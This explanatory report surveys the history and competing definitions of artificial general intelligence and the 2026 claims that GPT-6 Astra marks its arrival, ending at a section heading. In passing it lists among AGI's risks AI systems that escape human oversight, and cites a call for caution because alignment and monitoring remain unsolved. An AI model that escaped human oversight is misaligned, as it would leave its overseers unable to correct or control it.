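# Preparing Society for Artificial General Intelligence Within a Decade: What the Term Means and How to Discuss It

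## What is AGI, and why do people speak of preparing for it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks, from drafting a contract to learning an unfamiliar job. The term has no agreed definition, but several of the largest AI companies say they intend to build it. METR's *AGI*, a short briefing from a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, cites OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek as examples.

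The "general" in AGI refers to the range of tasks a system can do. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go, can only play Go. AlphaFold, from the same company, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Biologists rely on it, but it can't write a letter. Researchers call such systems narrow. The language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are far broader. The same model can translate a lease, repair a computer program and explain a tax form, although nobody built it specifically for any of those jobs. People disagree about whether that breadth already amounts to AGI.

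Three other terms come up often. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. An AI agent is a system that uses a model to do a job that takes many steps, such as writing and testing software, instead of answering one question at a time.

### Where the term came from

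The ambition to build AGI is much older than the term. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, as Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* recalls. No such machines appeared, and by the 1990s most researchers had turned to smaller problems they could solve, such as recognising speech or playing chess.

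The earliest known use of the phrase comes from outside AI research. In 1997 Mark Gubrud, at the University of Maryland, wrote *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about arms races, for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" he meant machines at least as complex and as fast as a human brain that could acquire general knowledge, reason with it, and be used in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to resemble a brain or be conscious, as long as they could replace people in tasks such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle.

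Gubrud cared about the replacement of people because, in his account, they, rather than materials or machines, limit how much a country can manufacture and how fast it can arm. Workers get tired, engineers make mistakes and soldiers resist being sent into senseless wars. Without them, a state could order its whole military economy into action at once. He also wondered how former wage-earners would live. The argument for preparing in advance is as old as the term AGI, since Gubrud concluded that governments would find it much easier to agree on controls and inspections while at peace than to stop an arms race that had already begun.

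AI researchers did not notice the paper, and the name reached them separately around 2002, when Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin about attempts to build broadly capable machines. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that their working title was "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial, so he emailed friends for something better. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but the main rival, "strong AI", implied that everyone else's AI was weak, which did not fit Deep Blue, the computer that had beaten the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Philosophers were also already using "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds. Goertzel admitted that "Artificial General Intelligence" was flawed too, because no real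 intelligence is completely general and nobody has a fully clear idea of what intelligence is.

The label brought scattered researchers together. Goertzel and a colleague, Bruce Klein, held a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, and the first full AGI conference followed in Memphis in 2008. Goertzel told Muehlhauser, in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), that the workshop made him realise how many researchers were keeping their work towards AGI quiet for fear of their reputations.

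Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, described the term AGI to Scientific American as an attempt to get back to the field's original goal. But some researchers disliked it from the start. Joanna Bryson of the Hertie School, who was working in AI at the time, took it as "a pejorative" because it divided researchers into those doing the real thing and those supposedly wasting their time. She has a point, since some of the supposedly trivial work, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped advance the whole field.

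### From a field to an arrival date

In Google DeepMind's podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg explains that he proposed AGI as the name of a field of study, not a machine. The field would work on systems that could learn, reason, use language and perhaps paint a picture. A typical AI program at the time did only one thing, such as play poker or turn text into speech. Then people began using the term online, and quite soon they were asking when AGI would arrive.

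Asking when AGI will arrive makes sense only if AGI is a kind of thing, what Legg calls a "category of artifacts", rather than a field of study. Anyone who wants to know whether it exists yet needs a definition to check it against. Legg had not supplied one, and he now says that this was perhaps a mistake. By August 2010, the term's meaning was shifting from the field to the artifact. Demis Hassabis, another founder of DeepMind, began a talk near San Francisco by saying he would discuss approaches to building something, then paused before saying "AGI". A profile republished by SPE, the petroleum engineers' society, attributes the pause to nerves about stating so large an ambition aloud.

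People then supplied their own definitions. Some expected AGI to be decades away and to transform the world, so they defined it by that transformation, such as its effect on economic growth. Legg defines it by comparison with ordinary people, and on his definition AGI need not revolutionise anything, because the typical person is no Mozart or Einstein. Mitchell describes how, as robots went on struggling with doorknobs and laundry, the common definitions gradually lost their connection with the physical world, until AGI came to mean what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Most present-day candidates for AGI would not have to grease a car, as Minsky's machine did.

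This history explains much of the confusion about when AGI will arrive. Legg says that when someone's forecast differs greatly from his, he often finds that they define AGI differently, and sometimes that they both expect the same events. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) also call AGI "a family of related concepts" rather than a single threshold. They caution that definitions don't explain all of the disagreement, since people with similar training, looking at the same data and using the same definition, still reach very different conclusions.

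### Uneven capability and superintelligence

AI can succeed at tasks that are very hard for people without being reliable at tasks most people find easy. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report*, an annual survey of the field, notes that Google's Gemini Deep Think earned a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a test of reading analog clocks was right only 50.1% of the time. People scored 90.1% on the same test, according to the trade outlet R&D World.

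Those two results may come from different models, but Legg describes the same thing within single systems. In late 2025 he pointed out that a model could handle some 150 languages, which no person can, yet misjudge which of two cars in a picture was larger because the more distant one looks smaller. He also thought systems at that time were poor at the kind of extended learning a new employee does in the first months of a job. These are examples of uneven capability, in which one system exceeds experts at some tasks and fails at others that most people find easy. Many researchers say "jagged" instead, after a phrase that VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* credits to Ethan Mollick.

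Particular examples of AI weaknesses go out of date quickly. Stanford HAI found that the success rate of AI agents on a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks had risen from 12% to about 66%. Legg sees no fundamental obstacle to fixing any of the weaknesses he lists, and expects developers to fix them over a number of years. But the general pattern has lasted since at least the 1980s, when roboticists were already remarking that tasks that are easy for people are hard for machines, and the reverse.

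The unevenness of AI's abilities complicates planning in two ways. First, there may be no single moment when AI matches people, because it will have long surpassed them at some tasks while still trailing them at others. Second, a system can be dangerous without being general. A model that excels at breaking into computer networks is a security problem even if it fails at simple tasks such as telling the time. Sarma and colleagues observe that several leading companies therefore tie their safety measures to specific dangerous abilities rather than to the arrival of AGI.

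Some psychologists would go further and drop the idea of general intelligence. Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that there is no such thing, "artificial or natural". She argues that different problems call for different abilities, and that these abilities can conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly, and for related reasons they are poor long-term planners. If she is right, it is a mistake to imagine AGI as a machine with a large amount of a single quality called intelligence. Her argument is less of a problem for a definition that only counts tasks, because a machine could match people at nearly all desk work whether or not a single faculty produced its abilities.

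Superintelligence, a step beyond AGI, means AI that far exceeds the best human performance across most cognitive tasks. Legg says he has tried several times to define it precisely and has found a serious problem with every attempt. He still expects it, on physical grounds. The brain runs on about 20 watts and its signals travel at about 30 metres per second, whereas a data centre can draw 200 megawatts and send signals at the speed of light. Those figures are a good reason to doubt that the brain marks an upper limit on intelligence, but they don't show whether or when anyone will learn to turn so much hardware into better thinking.

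Writers often conflate AGI with superintelligence. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the Marine Corps University's website, uses "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" as two names for an intellect that greatly exceeds humans in every relevant domain. A government preparing for AGI in that sense would be preparing for something very different from software with the abilities of a competent office worker.

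### Capability, deployment and change in society

People who agree on a definition of AGI can still be talking about different events. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. The first is capability, when a system with the defined ability exists somewhere, probably inside the company that made it. The second is deployment, when businesses and the public widely use products with that ability and have made it part of their working routines. The third is change in society, when the effects become measurable in productivity, employment, national security or relations between states.

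A computer scientist might predict "AGI by 2030" while an economist predicts no major effect on work until 2045, and both could be right. Suppose that in 2030 a company has a system that can do most office work as well as its staff. Hospitals, insurers and courts would still have to test it, settle who is liable for its mistakes, and rearrange jobs around it. If that took fifteen years, the computer scientist would have been right about when the capability arrived, and the economist about when it changed society.

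Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after the first factories adopted electric power. Software spreads faster. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues therefore caution against assuming that AI will take as long as earlier technologies did, and add that sufficiently capable AI might speed up its own adoption. The comparison with ChatGPT is limited, though, because opening an account takes a minute and is much closer to the second stage than to the third. Factory owners had electric motors for years before they got the full benefit from them.

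(Language models drafted most of the RAND study's prose, which its researchers then checked and revised. That would matter more if the three stages were an empirical finding. They are a way of sorting claims, and a reader can judge them directly.)

The stages also help governments decide when they must act. They need to protect against AI-assisted cyberattacks from the first stage, since one capable system can do harm if misused, even before anyone sells it. Employment and education policies can wait longer and respond to changes in the labour market, at least if the third stage does come slowly.

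### Why people speak of preparing

People argue for preparing for AGI because its possible effects are large. The benefits METR lists include a great increase in the intellectual labour available for medicine, energy and scientific research. The risks it lists include help with making biological weapons, automated hacking, mass manipulation of opinion, and AI systems that escape human oversight. It treats the effect on jobs and wages as contested.

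Legg told the heads of Britain's leading research universities that AGI was perhaps ten years away and would take on a significant fraction of the cognitive work that people do. He asked every department, from law to medicine, to work out what that would mean for its own subject. He is well placed to know how the technology is developing, but he also works for a company that is trying to build it, and other experts put the date much later.

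Preparing for AGI does not require accepting his date. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI to the contingencies that defence planners study. Planners prepare even for an attack they think unlikely if the damage would be great enough. Deciding what to prepare for is harder. In RAND's 2024 policy exercises, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University and longtime AGI researcher, told Scientific American that nobody could write a regulation to fit all the definitions.

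Anyone drafting a law or a budget therefore has to ask which meaning of AGI, if any, is definite enough to decide what should be done and when. Another question is whether people should debate the consequences before the technology exists, while they know least about it but still have the most freedom to choose. Gubrud argued in 1997 that they should.

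## How do the main definitions of AGI differ?

*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, by the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), reviews 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, including AGI. LawAI sorts the terms by whether they describe the form the machine would take, how researchers would reach it, how it would change society, or what dangerous things it could do. It does not pick a best definition, because people need definitions for different purposes. Researchers want a goal to build towards, social scientists want to study the effects, and legislators have to specify which systems a law covers. LawAI also cites work which found that AI researchers more often define "AI" itself by technical function, while policymakers more often define it by its likeness to human performance.

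Definitions of AGI differ in four ways. The first is the range of tasks, which can be everything people do, only cognitive tasks, or only work that someone would pay for. The second is whom the machine is compared with, such as a typical adult, a skilled worker or the best person in the world. The third is what counts as success, which can be doing tasks well, learning new ones, working without supervision or changing the world. The fourth is how to check whether a system meets the definition, which many published definitions don't specify. A small difference in any of these can determine whether a system counts as AGI.

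### Legg's minimal AGI

In his interview with Google DeepMind, Shane Legg describes the lower of his two levels, "minimal AGI", as an artificial agent that can do at least the mental tasks people can typically do. With a lower bar, a system could qualify while failing at things we would expect of anyone, and a much higher bar would exclude many people, even though we normally think of people as having general intelligence.

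His upper level, full AGI, covers the whole range of human cognition, including the ability to develop a new theory in physics or compose a great symphony. He separates the two levels because a developer who has built AI that matches ordinary human thinking may still not know how to build AI capable of extraordinary thinking.

Legg would test for minimal AGI in two phases. Evaluators first assemble a battery of tasks, perhaps thousands, for which they know how well people typically do. To pass, the system must reach that standard on every task. A team of people then spends a month or two, or longer, looking for any cognitive task that people can typically do and the system can't. They may use any method, including looking inside the system. Finding one such task would show that the system isn't AGI. If the team finds none after months of trying, Legg would say that AGI is here for most practical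 purposes.

The search makes up for a weakness of fixed tests. Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it is much easier to construct a test for a specific ability than for generality. Once a battery of tests exists, developers can also train their systems on similar tasks. They can't prepare in the same way for a search whose tasks haven't been chosen yet.

The test still has two problems. The first is the word "typically". Legg also speaks of basic things that we would expect "almost anybody" to do, which is a different standard. Half of all people score below the median on any given task, so hardly anyone could meet a standard that required reaching the median on thousands of tasks. A test made up of tasks that nearly everyone can do would be fairer and closer to his reason for choosing the bar. The second problem is the test's reliance on the team. If the team finds no failures after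 two months, the system might have no ordinary weaknesses, or the team might not have been very good at finding them.

Legg has since co-written a Google DeepMind paper that works out something like the first phase in detail. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight. The paper proposes giving the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. Developers should not have seen the tasks, and an independent party should check the results.

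Burnell and colleagues would publish a profile of how a system compares with the sample in each faculty, without combining the results into a total. They regard any system that lags behind people in even one faculty as short of human generality. They write that a system above the median in all ten would match at least half of the sample. This understates how well the system would compare, because far fewer than half of the people in the sample would be above the median in all ten themselves. If the faculties were independent, only about one person in a thousand would be (one half multiplied by itself ten times is 1/1,024). People who are good at one tend to be good at others, so the actual share would be larger, but still well short of half.

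The protocol is still a plan. The paper shows profiles only for hypothetical systems and reports large gaps in the available tests for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. It also reports that researchers have yet to show how a weakness in a particular faculty would affect performance in a real job.

### Levels of AGI

Legg also co-authored an earlier paper that proposed stages instead of a single threshold, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). It begins by reviewing nine earlier definitions and related ideas, several of which came with a test. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed five tasks: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a bug-free 10,000-line program, and converting mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols. According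 to *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), he asked for a single system that could do at least three of the five. Morris and colleagues object that passing such tasks doesn't show that a system is AGI, though failing them may show that it isn't. The AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman suggested giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could make $1 million within several months. Legg objects that a trading program might pass that kind of test while being unable to do anything else, and that many people would fail it.

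Two other researchers, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, argued in 2023 that language models already were AGI because they could discuss a wide range of topics, perform many kinds of tasks and work in several languages. Morris and colleagues agreed that breadth was essential but thought it insufficient, because a model can attempt any mathematical problem and still often get the answer wrong.

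They drew six principles from this review. Evaluators should judge a system by what it can do, regardless of how it does it, so AGI needn't be conscious or think like a person. They should measure both the range of tasks it can do and how well it does them. Physical skills are optional, but a system must be able to learn new tasks and ask for help when it needs it. A system qualifies if it could do the work, even if nobody has deployed it. Test tasks should resemble real-life tasks that people value, whether or not anyone pays for them. Finally, a definition should describe stages on the way to AGI as well as AGI itself.

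The result is a table with performance down the side and generality across the top. The examples date from 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow: a clearly defined task or set of tasks | General: a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | People doing small tasks through a website, as on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
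| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant | Not yet achieved |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
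| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, the chess program Stockfish | Superintelligence: not yet achieved |

The percentiles refer to people who have the skill in question. To be Competent at writing English, a system has to match the median adult who is literate and fluent in English, which is harder than matching the median of all adults. But a system needs to reach its overall level only on most cognitive tasks, so it may be Superhuman at some and fall short of that level at others.

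Morris and colleagues say that Competent AGI is probably the best match for Legg's definition, but a system could meet either definition without meeting the other. Suppose a system does as well as the median professional at 80% of cognitive tasks but can't read a clock. It would have a good claim to be Competent AGI, since it reaches the standard on most tasks, but being unable to read a clock would be enough to fail Legg's test. A system that matches the average adult at every task but a trained specialist at none would pass Legg's test without being Competent AGI.

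The framework has a separate scale for autonomy. At the lowest level, AI is a tool and a person has full control. At the higher levels, it acts as a consultant, a collaborator, an expert and finally a fully independent agent. The scale is separate because people choose how much independence to give a system. One hospital could use a very capable model only to answer doctors' questions, while another could let the same model order tests. The risks would differ even though the capability was the same.

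*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) criticises the horizontal axis as too crude and proposes graded levels of generality. Their objection, as summarised in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), is that Morris and colleagues treat a system as either narrow or general. That leaves no obvious place for a system that can do all the work of a law firm and nothing else. Morris and colleagues admit that they place systems on the vertical axis only approximately, and that a firm classification would need a standard set of tasks, which doesn't exist.

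*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) raises a different doubt. It counts Levels of AGI among the definitions that start with apparently neutral aims, such as a common language, and leave open what AI ought to be for. This matters for the fifth principle, for example, because someone has to decide which tasks people value, and software engineers would draw up a different list than nurses would.

### Ten domains and a score

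In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) rate AI systems with a number instead of a level. They define AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. They take their account of cognition from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which most major individual intelligence tests now draw on.

Psychologists built that theory by giving people many different tests and looking for scores that rise and fall together, a method called factor analysis. If people who do well at one kind of puzzle usually do well at another, the two probably rely on a common ability. The theory has three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. A standard version lists 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory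 ones and made ten domains from the rest. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces how the scoring follows from the theory.

Each domain is worth ten points out of 100, and 100 means AGI. Their published scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025, were:

| Domain | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, common sense | 8 | 9 |
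| Reading and writing | Understanding a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unfamiliar rule | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and rearranging a list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Mentally rotating a shape | 0 | 4 |
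| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reacting quickly to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Ten of the 30 points that separate the models came from sight and hearing, which GPT-4 lacked. Another 17 came from reasoning, mathematics, and reading and writing. Long-term memory storage did not improve, and neither did avoiding invented facts, for which both models scored zero.

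Hendrycks and colleagues divided each domain's ten points among narrower abilities. Induction, the ability to discover a rule from examples, is worth four points. Planning is worth one, the same as keeping a musical beat, though an employer would hardly weigh those two equally. They gave the ten domains equal weight to reward breadth, and they accept that other weightings could be reasonable. Anyone who quotes the 57% score is therefore relying on their weighting.

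The scores also depend on judgement. The definition specifies tasks and gives sample questions, but evaluators have to find the best available tests and mark the answers themselves. This keeps the definition from going out of date when developers train their models on a particular benchmark, but two careful evaluators could publish different totals for the same model. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways of settling claims about AGI, credits the definition with using a theory that its proponents can't revise to suit themselves. It criticises the discretion they still have over the weights, the conditions for testing memory and the way of combining the scores. They also don't say whether a system may rely on a person to prompt it.

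Hendrycks and colleagues set a higher standard than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. They explain that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every tested dimension, and that a college degree wouldn't be enough. They also say that the score doesn't directly predict automation or indicate whether a system can earn money, pointing out that the iPhone generated billions of dollars without being intelligent.

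### How a system could score 90% and fail

Hendrycks and colleagues raise the case of a system with full marks in nine domains and none in long-term memory storage. Each domain is worth 10%, so adding the scores gives 90%, but the system would fail a definition that requires all ten.

The same system fails the first phase of Legg's test. A typical set of tasks would include remembering the name of someone you met yesterday, or following a new office procedure that a colleague explained on Monday. People can typically do both, but the system can't, and its strength in other areas doesn't compensate.

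The system isn't AGI for Hendrycks and colleagues either, because they require 100%. But a newspaper or a minister would probably read 90% as "almost there". Hendrycks and colleagues warn against this reading. They describe such a system as having a form of amnesia and recommend publishing the full profile along with the total. They also compare the mind to an engine whose weakest components limit its power. The same system would get zero if they took this comparison literally and used the lowest of the ten scores as the overall score, or 82% if they kept adding the scores but counted memory storage double.

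"Levels of AGI" gives no clear answer. The system does well at most tasks, as the levels require, but Morris and colleagues also call the ability to learn new tasks a prerequisite for generality. The answer depends on whether learning that disappears at the end of a conversation counts.

A developer could also let the system keep notes in a file and consult them every morning. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole product, including its built-in tools, as long as the people in the comparison could use the same tools. Hendrycks and colleagues are more suspicious of such aids. They call workarounds that hide a missing ability "capability contortions". One example is making a model reread a huge amount of text because it can't remember any of it, which they argue breaks down in tasks that depend on weeks of accumulated experience. An employer only needs to know whether the notes work,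 but someone trying to predict what the system will do in an unfamiliar job also needs to know whether it has learned anything.

### OpenAI's "most economically valuable work"

OpenAI's 2018 charter, as METR quotes it, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is about paid work rather than mental abilities, which makes it more useful to anyone worried about jobs. Measuring it requires first deciding what almost every word means, even though governments already collect statistics on occupations and wages that make it seem easy to measure.

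"Most" work could mean most jobs, tasks, hours or wages. Suppose a small economy has 60 cooks and care workers who earn $20,000 a year each, and 40 lawyers and programmers who earn $60,000 each. An AI that outperforms all the lawyers and programmers, but none of the cooks and care workers, outperforms people in 40% of the jobs. Those jobs pay $2.4 million of the $3.6 million in total wages, or two-thirds, so the AI counts as AGI if "most" is measured by wages but not if it is measured by jobs. An AI might also do 80% of the tasks in every job better than people do and still be unable to take over any job completely. The threshold is unclear too, since "most" might mean just over half or nearly all.

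"Valuable" is even harder to define. A parent who looks after a child at home earns nothing, while a nanny earns a wage for the same work. Prices also change in response to AI. If translation software becomes excellent and almost free, translators' pay will fall, and translation will make up a smaller share of economically valuable work just when machines can do it well. Unless someone specifies a list of work and uses prices from a particular year, progress in AI could change what a system must do to count as AGI.

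Morris and colleagues add that some abilities we associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, have no well-defined price. They also warn that people may count only the value a system earns in the market, which would exclude a system that could do the work but that law or custom kept businesses from using. They think OpenAI's closure of its robotics division in 2021 suggests that the company doesn't count physical labour as "work". However, OpenAI can change its plans without changing the definition.

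OpenAI's charter doesn't specify which people a system must beat to "outperform humans", or whether its cost counts. A system could do better work than the average accountant but worse work than the best one, or do better work than both at a higher cost. Morris and colleagues place OpenAI's definition at their Exceptional level, the 99th percentile of skilled adults, but a reader who took "humans" to mean ordinary workers would place it two levels lower. The charter also requires a system to be "highly autonomous" without specifying how long it must work without help. Sarma and colleagues use a similar definition in their RAND study, but they require only work "at or above human level", and they specify that they mean task performance, not the independent pursuit of goals. An assistant that does excellent work under constant direction could therefore be AGI under RAND's definition but not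 under OpenAI's.

### Experts, fast learners and changed economies

METR uses AGI to mean AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, even in complex projects that last for months. The length of the projects matters as much as the expertise. An AI that answers any single legal question as well as a senior lawyer may be unable to run a lawsuit, which involves remembering what the client said in March, noticing in June that the strategy isn't working, and changing it. METR's definition would exclude the imaginary system with no long-term memory unless its notes were very good. But because the definition doesn't require AI to do all non-physical work, an AI that meets it could still fail Legg's test because of an odd gap in its abilities.

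Other definitions set a higher standard. Some forecasters use "top-expert-dominating AI" to mean AI that is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* includes a definition that requires AI to perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans. No living person meets that standard, and a system that did would be closer to superintelligence than to Legg's minimal AGI.

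In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills across a range of tasks, given what it already knew and how much experience it has had. He argued against measuring skill alone because developers can produce it by giving a program enough examples or built-in knowledge. A program can become excellent at chess this way without being able to learn a different game. If one player reaches a certain standard after 100 games and another needs ten million, they are equally skilled, but Chollet would call the first more intelligent. His original puzzles test how well a solver learns from little experience by showing a few pairs of small coloured grids, from which the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

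Hendrycks and colleagues treat such puzzles as one part of their reasoning domain, worth a few points, while Chollet thinks they test what is central to intelligence. The disagreement has practical consequences. A system that learns slowly but has seen examples of nearly everything could take over much routine office work. It would be much less useful in the first week of an epidemic caused by an unknown virus, when there are few examples to learn from.

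Some definitions specify only the effects AI would have on society or the economy. Transformative AI means AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. METR, citing Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also lists a definition under which AGI would bring 10% annual growth in world output. At that rate the world economy would double in a little over seven years, compared with more than two decades at about 3%, which is closer to its usual pace. A reported profit threshold also defines AGI by its economic effect.

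These definitions avoid arguments about measuring ability by time, puzzles or percentiles. A collection of narrow systems could qualify if together they changed the economy enough. But the definitions require the last of RAND's three stages, change in society, so a machine that passed every other test wouldn't qualify until people had put it to wide use. People can also confirm an effect only after it has happened. Economic statistics arrive late, and historians still argue about when the industrial revolution began.

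### What a ministry, a school system and a security agency would learn

A finance ministry depends heavily on taxes on wages, so it would want to know how much paid work AI can take over. OpenAI's definition comes closest to measuring this, provided the ministry specifies which jobs and prices it means. METR's would help it spot a threat to professional salaries, which in many countries bring in a large share of income tax. Both omit the cost of running the AI. If a system does an accountant's work better than the accountant but costs twice the salary, the ministry will keep collecting the accountant's taxes. A 10% growth rate would reflect cost, adoption and other factors, but it would appear in the figures too late for the ministry to prepare. It also doesn't show how gains are distributed, and a country's tax revenue could fall while world output soared. Minimal AGI and the Hendrycks score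 are less useful here, except as early warnings that a wide range of office work might soon be possible to automate.

Schools have more to gain from a profile. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing machines with adults who finished upper secondary education, so an education department could see in which faculties machines match its own school leavers. The Hendrycks table already gives GPT-5 ten out of ten for both writing and mathematics. Those scores, not the total of 57%, gave teachers good reason by 2025 to reconsider what an unsupervised essay or problem sheet proves about a pupil. If minimal AGI arrived, schools could no longer plan lessons around ordinary cognitive tasks that machines can't do, because there would be none left. Chollet's measure would help schools judge the narrower idea that pupils should concentrate on unfamiliar problems because machines need so many examples.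 None of these measures can settle what children ought to learn. Schools also teach children to get along with one another and to take part in public life, which OpenAI's definition omits because it isn't paid work.

A general definition of AGI is least useful to a security agency, which needs to know the most dangerous thing a system can do. Averages and minimum standards both obscure that. The agency would want a team of searchers as determined as Legg's, but looking for harmful tasks the system can do rather than ordinary tasks it fails. Hendrycks and colleagues define two dangerous kinds of system separately from AGI and say they could arrive before or after it. "Pandemic AI" could engineer and produce a new pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI" could carry out sophisticated attacks on power grids or financial systems. Levels of AGI helps somewhat because it has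 a column for narrow systems and a scale for autonomy. Morris and colleagues also warn in it about the order in which skills arrive, giving the example of an AI that becomes expert in chemical engineering before it is any good at ethical reasoning. METR's months-long projects matter to the agency as well, since a serious attack on a network can take that long. The agency could not use the definition of transformative AI to identify a threat in time.

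Even the right kind of definition can become outdated. LawAI describes how the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" in the 1990s to keep powerful computing away from adversaries. The initial threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second was a reasonable proxy for powerful computing when officials chose it, but ordinary computers soon exceeded it. The government had to revise the threshold six times within a decade, while the controls became less and less effective.

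## Has AGI already arrived?

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by welcoming reporters to "the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted on X that "AGI has arrived".

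Neither Huang nor Brockman offered a testable definition of AGI. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that Huang gave no definition and attributes the phrase "systems generally smarter than humans" to Brockman. That phrase does not specify which humans or which tasks. AGI arrived years ago by some of the definitions in the previous section, but by others Astra falls short or nobody has checked whether it qualifies.

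### What Brockman and Huang claimed

Brockman's claim is more tentative than the headlines about it. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he calls AGI "this blurry thing". He says OpenAI once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise, but it hasn't happened that way. He thinks a model from about this time will cross most people's threshold for AGI, but it could be Astra, the model before it or the one after.

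His main reason is computer use. Earlier models could operate software only if someone had written a connector for it, and many programs have none. Astra can work from the screen with a keyboard and mouse, as a person does, so in principle it can use any program a person can. Fortune (2026) reports that Brockman sees this as a possible start of the AGI era. This is a reasonable argument about the range of tasks Astra can attempt, but it is much weaker evidence of how well Astra does them.

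OpenAI as a company was more reserved. Its official launch posts listed benchmark results and did not use the term AGI, as The Next Web observed. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a news report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Days earlier, chief executive Sam Altman had dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term", according to AInauten's *OpenAI hails ‘new era of artificial general intelligence’ with Astra model release*.

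Huang had already said the same thing in March, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* That time he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw, according to TechSpot (2026). He has a large financial interest in the answer. Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, and in his September post he promised that 400,000 more Nvidia chips would come online next. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had just called the town "the birthplace of AGI". The Next Web points out that none of this makes the claim false. But Huang offered only his word for it, and his financial interest is a good reason not to rely on his word.

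On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution. He argued that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring (getting AI systems to do what people intend, and checking that they do) well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. His argument did not depend on whether Astra was AGI.

### The case that AGI came before Astra

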